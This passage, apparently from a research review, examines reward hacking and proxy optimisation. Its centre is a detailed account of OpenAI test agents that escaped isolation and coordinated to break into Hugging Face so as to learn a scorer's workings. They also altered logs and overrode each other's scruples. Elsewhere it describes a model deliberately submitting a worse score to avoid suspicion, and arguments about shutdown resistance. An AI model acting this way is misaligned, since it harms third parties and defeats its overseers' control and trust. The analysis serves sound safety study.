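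Changing the instructions is the easiest of these measures, and it works even on loopholes the developer has not found. But it leaves the model practised at taking shortcuts, and the developer has to trust that the model will take them only when permitted. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations. It also doesn't improve the work, since a program that returns 11 and 29 is no more useful when the instructions allow it.

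The curves measured by Gao and colleagues suggest a fourth remedy, which is to stop training before the true score falls. That requires a trustworthy measure of the true score, and a developer who had one would probably train on it. Stopping o3's training earlier would have made the model less sensitive to its grader, but presumably less capable too. Developers are instead greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase.

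A developer can combine repairs with mild permission, fixing the loopholes it knows about and using permission to limit the damage from those it doesn't. It would also help to keep some tests, including tests for reward-seeking, out of training, as with user surveys on a social media feed.

### Artificial experiments and production models

Much of this evidence comes from situations that researchers built to produce the problem. Anthropic's researchers told the model about the shortcuts and picked tasks where those shortcuts worked. The o3 checkpoints, unlike released models, had no safety training. The honesty test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task. These experiments show that the problem can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary training.

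In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same method to try to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

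Similar behaviour has appeared in production models without anyone planting it, which is the best answer to the objection that such results are artificial. Early in the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, its written reasoning included guesses about what a grader would check, and the model adjusted its work to match. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was taking a grader into account, even though neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks that were not. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

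Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, describes how the model gained access to a task's correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who looked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed this behaviour.

Reading a model's reasoning helps detect reward-seeking but does not catch all of it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the user asked for an odd number, a block of technical data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

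These findings make it hard to dismiss reward-seeking as a product of the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents pursuing a test score broke into another company's systems. Anthropic also found a wider effect, in which cheating on tests spreads to sabotage and deceit, but the evidence for it is weaker because it still comes mainly from models that researchers had deliberately exposed to shortcuts.

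## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face over a test score

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity test and had not asked for the attack. Most of the agents were trying to find out how the test's scorer worked so they could get a pass they had not earned.

The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct their side of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the testing organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

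### The test and what counted as a pass

The test was *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux operating system and the V8 engine that runs code in browsers such as Chrome. In each task, the agent gets the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove that its attack works, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret value that only a successful attack should be able to reach.

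Under the published rules, an agent needs the right flag to complete a task, but the flag alone is not enough. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first agent used the intended flaw or some easier shortcut. The flag is a proxy metric for skill at exploiting that flaw, and the judge is meant to catch cases where an agent gets the flag without exploiting it. By this standard, the best model in the original study, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 157 of the 898 tasks.

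OpenAI's version left out the judge. Its instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, but its scorer checked only the flag.

Many of the tasks were also impossible, because some real flaws cannot be turned into an attack of this kind and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers put the share of impossible tasks at roughly 30–40%. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. That figure may be lower partly because a scorer that checks only the flag also counts flags obtained in other ways.

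OpenAI had therefore given many agents impossible tasks by mistake, and these agents were the main cause of the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

The test conditions made the problem worse. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards its products use to block risky cybersecurity work and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way out of its test environment.

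### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got round their isolation by exploiting weaknesses in a shared service that supplied them with software.

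On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas on a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part in it.

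Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have passed them if they had submitted those flags. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to examine their transcripts. Many called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the judge would disqualify any agent whose transcript showed the flag before a legitimate attack.

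The agents therefore put most of their effort into making a false pass look real. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scorer for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, but others persuaded it to go ahead.

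The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find the scorer's code there, or records of earlier attempts that would reveal how it worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
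| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's technical report instead emphasises agents looking for solutions online. Both motives were clearly present, and OpenAI also accepts in its summary that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

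The agents did real damage, although it could have been much worse. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

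None of this raised the agents' scores, because they were trying to fool a judge that OpenAI had never installed. In the experiments on o3, researchers planted beliefs about a grader, and the model changed its behaviour to match. Here the agents picked up a false belief about the scorer from a research paper and broke into another company's systems because of it.

### What the agents recognised as out of bounds

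The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test. In the transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was allowed. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Messages from other agents could override such doubts. In an example from OpenAI's summary, an agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

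A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. But ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

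The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, all apparently small tests. In their written reasoning, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and wrote very little about deceiving people. But people would have had to rely on the same records, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

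### What OpenAI noticed and what it left running

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during an ExploitGym run | Received an alert, traced it to the run and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
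| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages |
| 7 July | Began a new round of tests | Allowed cybersecurity tests to resume |
| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | Left the tests running |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Left the tests running, unaware of the attack |

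The decision of 27 June stands out because the responders had already connected the message board to the test. Yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage eight days later. They treated the outage as a break-in to a piece of software. They repaired the software, reported the flaw to its maker and restarted the tests with the same research model and many of the same impossible tasks. By the next day, the agents had found a new way onto the internet.

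OpenAI did not end the attack either. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators suspect an outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents running on another internal model had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked its agents to it, and said so publicly the next day.

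OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it writes "should have" instead of "could have".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped all training on it by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses delayed its work on new models in the same summer that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to slow development.

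The company tightened the isolation of its test environments and limited their internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. These monitors had not covered the July tests. In June, the run had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

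OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the event. OpenAI had also improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the first result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something new.

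OpenAI is also changing the metric by expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Under a rule that rewards only flags, an agent that correctly reports an impossible task scores zero, so it would score higher on average by cheating if it had any chance of getting away with it. If, for example, an honest report earned half a point and a flag earned one, cheating would raise the average score only if it succeeded more than half the time. A model might then give up on tasks that are hard but possible, so the grader has to be able to distinguish these from impossible ones.

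OpenAI also plans to judge how a model completes a task as well as whether it does. The agents in July expected such a check and put most of their effort into defeating it. Checking the method is still better than relying on the flag alone, but developers will have to prevent models from tampering with the check or deceiving it.

### Limits of the investigation

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the training that produced the behaviour, the later activity inside OpenAI's systems and the company's response. The timeline of what OpenAI knew and decided therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account.

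OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

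Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made mistakes, and the investigators worried that it described the agents too charitably. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR had earlier called for investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data. It could do neither here, but it did interview staff and read unredacted transcripts, which is more access than outsiders usually get. The basic facts are fairly certain because OpenAI's account and the agents' messages agree on them, but the counts of motives are much less certain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the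 exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot check how clearly the prompt ruled out shortcuts.

### Warning, misnomer or security failure

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, considers the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Cotra had expected a few agents that had broken out separately, but found a large group that had worked together for days and covered its tracks. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this felt to Cotra more than halfway to an AI takeover. Another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and Cotra thought they would probably be capable of it within six months. These agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have if people rather than a scorer had stood in their way.

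This forecast extrapolates from very few data points, and it concerns what agents might try as well as what they can do. Still, the modest damage is weak evidence against it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* responds to people who found the outcome reassuring by noting that the first symptom of cancer may be only a mild cough. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to face the implications of the first publicly known attack that AI agents designed and carried out themselves.

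Other commentators object to the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion or malice. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, told Scientific American that the agents were not really "running amok". Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, explains in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless they are trained not to.

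This describes how the attack began better than a story of rebellion does. It also fits OpenAI's finding that the research model cheated and probed the surrounding systems more as its training went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it. But it is not a full explanation, because the agents were not simply doing what the scorer rewarded. The scorer would have passed them without any attack, and some agents sacrificed their own scores to help others. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted by Governance Intelligence, rightly points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards, but he also says that the system "followed specific instructions". As the investigators describe them, the instructions forbade the shortcuts.

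The third view is that this was mainly a security failure. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need the service they escaped through. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training could lead to a hacking incident. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for assessing the risk only once, at the start, instead of reconsidering, each time the agents gained new capabilities, whether to continue the test.

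OpenAI answers that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, and that some tasks needed the service to install software. But the warnings in May and June came from flaws the agents had already used, and a test with no route to the internet would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. Better security would not have changed what the agents tried to do. As early as 8 May, an agent facing a blocked spreadsheet task tried to break out and failed. The security failure let the agents reach Hugging Face, but they were trying to get out because of their training and the impossible tasks.

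### Whether it was a loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The agents were outside anyone's control for several days, but the incident did not meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

| Element | Evidence from the incident |
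| --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI systems | Present: two language models, one of them also on public sale |
| Acting outside anyone's control | Largely present from 8 to 13 July: no person directed the attack, and OpenAI did not know about it |
| Undermining oversight | Partly present: agents evaded automated security checks and altered records, but mainly to fool the scorer |
| Control extremely costly or impossible to regain | Missing: OpenAI could stop the runs and lock away the model once it knew |

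OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster and delay its research to regain control. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version of the model that was still in use. But the agents depended throughout on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off, and there is no sign that they set up copies of themselves elsewhere.

The incident clearly meets the broader definition used by Uuk and colleagues, because OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents. On the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which is also broader, it is near the boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control, depending on how severe one considers the damage to Hugging Face.

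OpenAI's power to stop the agents was of no use while the company did not know what they were doing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. OpenAI's monitoring did detect the agents in June, three weeks before the company stopped them, but the staff who saw the alert let the test continue.

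## The argument that optimising a proxy ends in loss of control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to raise a test score, and nobody controlled them for several days. One incident cannot establish that bad metrics lead to loss of control in general, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for this in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to set a limit in advance on how far they optimise their systems. Without one, they expect continued optimisation to end in an irreversible loss of control.

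The argument runs as follows:

1. Training never produces a system that fully achieves its training objective.
2. That objective never fully captures the intended goal.
3. Strong optimisation turns such gaps harmful, and nobody can tell in advance when this will happen.
4. Capable agents resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal.
5. Developers therefore have to limit optimisation before the metric fails and before people lose the ability to intervene.

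Other researchers had already defended most of these claims separately. Maier and colleagues connect them in a single argument, which makes it easier to see which parts are well supported.

### Why training and objectives fall short

A trained model can miss its objective for three reasons. No model of finite size can represent the best possible solution (approximation error). The training data are only a sample of the cases the system will meet (estimation error). And the training algorithm stops before it finds the best version of the model (optimisation error). If L is the loss that training tries to reduce, f* the best possible solution and f̂ the model that training actually produces, then

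L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

The model achieves its objective only if the total is zero, and in practice it never is. An image classifier, for example, will always get some pictures wrong.

This is correct, but it is weak evidence of danger, because a classifier that errs once in a million pictures also falls short. Falling short is also not always bad. Although Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more, the optimisation error can be negative, because a model whose training stopped early sometimes does better on new cases than the one that fits the training data best. If the objective is a flawed proxy, a system that pursues it less thoroughly may also serve the intended goal better. The estimation error matters most, because it can change what a system learns to do, as it did for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

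The gap between objective and goal is harder to close. People's preferences are vague and depend on context, different people mean different things by "truthful", and even one person's choices are often inconsistent. A reward model trained on human judgements has the same problems. A perfect objective for a general-purpose assistant is therefore very unlikely, though some narrow tasks, such as CoinRun, have one.

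The point about inconsistent preferences also weakens the next step of the argument. The theorems on over-optimisation assume a "true value" that the proxy diverges from, but if even a single person has no coherent ranking of outcomes, it is unclear what that value would be.

### Why extreme errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the main mathematical support for this argument. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they treat the proxy as true value plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The answer depends largely on how often extreme values occur in the distributions of G and ξ, that is, on their tails. Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve, which has light tails, and much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution such as that of wealth.

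| True value | Error | Effect of selecting ever more strictly on the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy tail | Lighter tail | The proxy remains an excellent guide |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The proxy gets less informative, but true value keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | True value levels off |
| Bounded | Heavy tail | True value rises, then falls back to that of a random pick |
| No lower limit | Heavy tail, heaviest for the worst options | True value can fall without limit |

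In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the bell-curve outcome benign because optimising the proxy still helps achieve the goal, even though the correlation between the two fades.

Only the last row describes a catastrophe. In the other rows, the error is independent of the true value, so choosing the option with the higher score is never worse on average than choosing at random. This is because raising an option's true value can only raise its score and its chance of being chosen. Heavy tails alone can therefore eliminate the gains from optimising, but the result can be worse than a random choice only if large errors are more common among bad options.

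Reward hacking can produce errors of this kind, because the same shortcut raises the score and spoils the work. Suppose an option's true value follows a standard normal distribution and the score usually equals it. Each option has a 1% chance of a fault that adds 100 points to its score and lowers its true value by 5, so any faulty option scores higher than every sound one.

| Options searched | Chance that a faulty option wins | Winner's average true value |
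| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 63% | −2.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | −1.1 |

With 20 options, there is an 82% chance that none is faulty, in which case the winner is worth 1.87 on average. Otherwise a faulty option wins, with an average value of about −4.9. The winner's average value across both cases is therefore about 0.6. With 1,000 options, about ten are faulty, and the winner is the best of those ten. The best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.5, and subtracting 5 gives −3.5.

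The average recovers slightly in the last row because the search now picks the best of about 10,000 faulty options. The search would need tens of billions of options to match the value it achieved with eight. The fault adds a fixed 100 points, so the error is bounded, and this scorer would count as harmless under a theorem about unlimited optimisation. Such theorems can be a poor guide to the amounts of optimisation that people use.

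The example also supports the claim that the breaking point is hard to find in advance. Someone who checked 20 options at random would have an 82% chance of seeing the score and true value agree perfectly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about the top half. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real metrics could reach.

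They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure produced satisfaction of 986, against 56,539 for the best version. The researchers present this as an illustration, not strong evidence about real systems.

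### Is harmful over-optimisation the default?

Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They argue that a system with many abilities can go wrong in many ways the proxy does not cover, so its errors are unlikely to have thin tails.

The most direct measurement is evidence against this argument. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the usual penalty for keeping a language model close to its starting point. They proved that if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under this penalty while being no more useful than before training. If the errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty makes the model more and more useful. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

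Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety, however. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on over-optimising reward models, the true score eventually fell, possibly because errors were larger for worse answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case where error and true value are linked in this way, and the average true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1) as the selection threshold m rises. A larger b means a lighter tail, so in this case a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster. To judge safety, one therefore needs to know which options have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

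### Neth's two conditions

In an essay on proxies, Neth examines when maximising one is harmful, without making assumptions about tails. The essay builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, but limited resources, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another. The proxy counts only some of the features.

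A system that fully maximises this proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level. If any of them were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a counted feature and score higher.

Neth gives two conditions under which this is bad:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best achievable state has some uncounted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
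- **Actual Balance:** some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best achievable state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Optimising a bad proxy can therefore still improve a bad situation. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

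These conditions assume very little about true value. Minimal Balance requires only that some state is best, and Actual Balance only that people can rank states as better or worse, so inconsistent preferences are less of a problem here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell earlier used a condition that excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, but Neth objects that proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

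The result concerns complete maximisation and does not indicate how soon the harm begins. According to the first step of the argument, training never reaches complete maximisation. Neth's conditions are therefore a good reason to distrust a proxy that someone intends to optimise as far as possible, but they cannot show that a particular training run has gone too far.

### Stopping training in time

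*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that developers can stop optimising a proxy before the true reward starts to fall, if they know an upper limit on the distance between the two rewards. The paper describes an agent's behaviour as a point in a space that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in that space, and the distance between the proxy and the true reward is the angle θ between their directions.

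The agent's possible behaviours can be represented as points in a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent in the direction that increases the proxy until it reaches a face, and then along that face. Moving along the face can take the agent away from the true goal.

If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle θ, and the agent moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, then the true reward's direction is at most φ + θ from the agent's. The true reward keeps rising while that sum is below 90 degrees. Developers can therefore stop optimising when φ reaches 90° − θ, where the proxy's gain per unit of movement has fallen to sin θ times its maximum. If they know that θ is at most 30 degrees, they stop when the rate has fallen to half its maximum.

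Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, mostly grids, trees and random networks. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so over-optimisation was common but not the usual result. Early stopping prevented it every time, but gave up on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule guards against the worst true reward that the bound allows.

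The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the developers assumed, and the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. The second method is realistic where judging is expensive but possible. For example, a hospital could pay doctors to assess a sample of patients.

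For a general-purpose agent, the bound has to cover situations nobody has tested, including ones where the scorer has a rare fault. Testing a sample of situations can support an estimate, but it cannot rule out such a fault. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that nobody can currently prove where the breaking point is for such an agent, but their claim is too strong for narrower systems.

### From a harmful system to one that resists

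In the faulty-scorer example, a person can still reject the highest-scoring option. To argue that optimising a proxy leads to loss of control and not only to harm, Maier and colleagues rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a capable agent reason to seek resources and avoid being stopped. They say their conclusion is conditional on this claim.

Proponents argue that training favours resistance to shutdown and modification, because behaviour that keeps a system running and hard to modify leads to higher scores. They also argue that developers cannot simply train a system not to resist, because "do not resist" would be another objective with gaps. They point to laboratory tests in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid shutdown.

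The tail results support this step less than the paper suggests. If instrumental convergence is true, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to avoid shutdown whether further optimisation is harmful or useless. Even an agent with a good goal might have such a reason. The risk of losing control depends mainly on whether agents act on these reasons, and how far they go to avoid shutdown.

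### The case against instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the best-known version of the claim. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking whether Sia would be more likely than chance to make certain choices.

Gallow finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and prefer choices that allow more choices later, but has no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. If all Sia wants is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, amassing resources would only delay that. Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

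Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only the last of these claims supports the fear of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it.

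Supporters of the claim often cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, an agent that shuts down has only one possible future, while an agent that keeps running has many. If one shuffles the rewards among the possible states, the best state will usually be one that the agent can reach only by staying on. With three running states and one shutdown state, each equally likely to be best, shutdown is best a quarter of the time.

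Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that the agent does best by going there under most rewards. Defenders can accept this, but then adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. Or they can say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states an option leads to is not a good predictor of behaviour. What an agent would do under most shuffled versions of its goals is also weak evidence of what it will do under its actual goals.

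Thorstad's case against severe misalignment is weaker because it relies partly on language models' moral understanding. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give people tumours for research. But a model's ability to explain why something is wrong is weak evidence that it won't do it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that what they were doing was out of bounds, and did it anyway.

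### Replies to the critics

Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney uses a more general model than Turner and colleagues did to show that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that this often doesn't help to predict behaviour. Without knowing an agent's goals, one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power, since whether money or technical knowledge is more useful depends on what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. If so, the present behaviour of weaker agents is limited evidence about the behaviour of much stronger ones.

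*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes an argument that doesn't assume goals are random. If people might override an agent that has a settled goal, the agent can expect to achieve less of that goal. In the simplest case, the expected loss is q × d, where q is the chance of an override and d is how much of the goal the agent would lose if overridden. Any such agent gains something by making an override less likely. But if q is 1% and an override would lose the agent the whole goal, removing the threat completely gains it only 1% of the goal, and it may lose more than that by resisting. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size.

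An agent that cares about human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but it might still ensure that they never use their power to stop it. This would resemble the passive form of loss of control, in which people keep formal authority but do not exercise it.

Clark's argument does not cover every agent. An agent that is uncertain about its own goal may, under certain conditions, accept correction because the correction gives it information about that goal. Researchers have also proposed deliberately giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they would have no preference between shutting down earlier and later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards preserving goals, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

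Both sides' arguments rely heavily on agents with random or fixed goals, and developers don't straightforwardly produce either kind. Training for helpfulness should make catastrophic goals rarer than they would be in a random draw, but training for persistence on long tasks makes access and continued operation more useful to the agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over servers in pursuit of a test score, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts, but they made little effort to hide from people.

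### How well each step holds up

| Claim | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Training never fully achieves its objective | Practically certain, but true of harmless systems too |
| The objective never fully captures the goal | Very plausible for general-purpose AI; false for some narrow tasks |
| Strong optimisation of a proxy can do harm | Proved, under specific conditions |
| Strong optimisation does harm by default | Plausible, with mixed evidence |
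| Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance | Plausible for general-purpose AI; false where people can bound the gap |
| Capable agents have some reason to avoid correction | Plausible, especially for agents with settled goals |
| They will act on it until people permanently lose control | Assumed |

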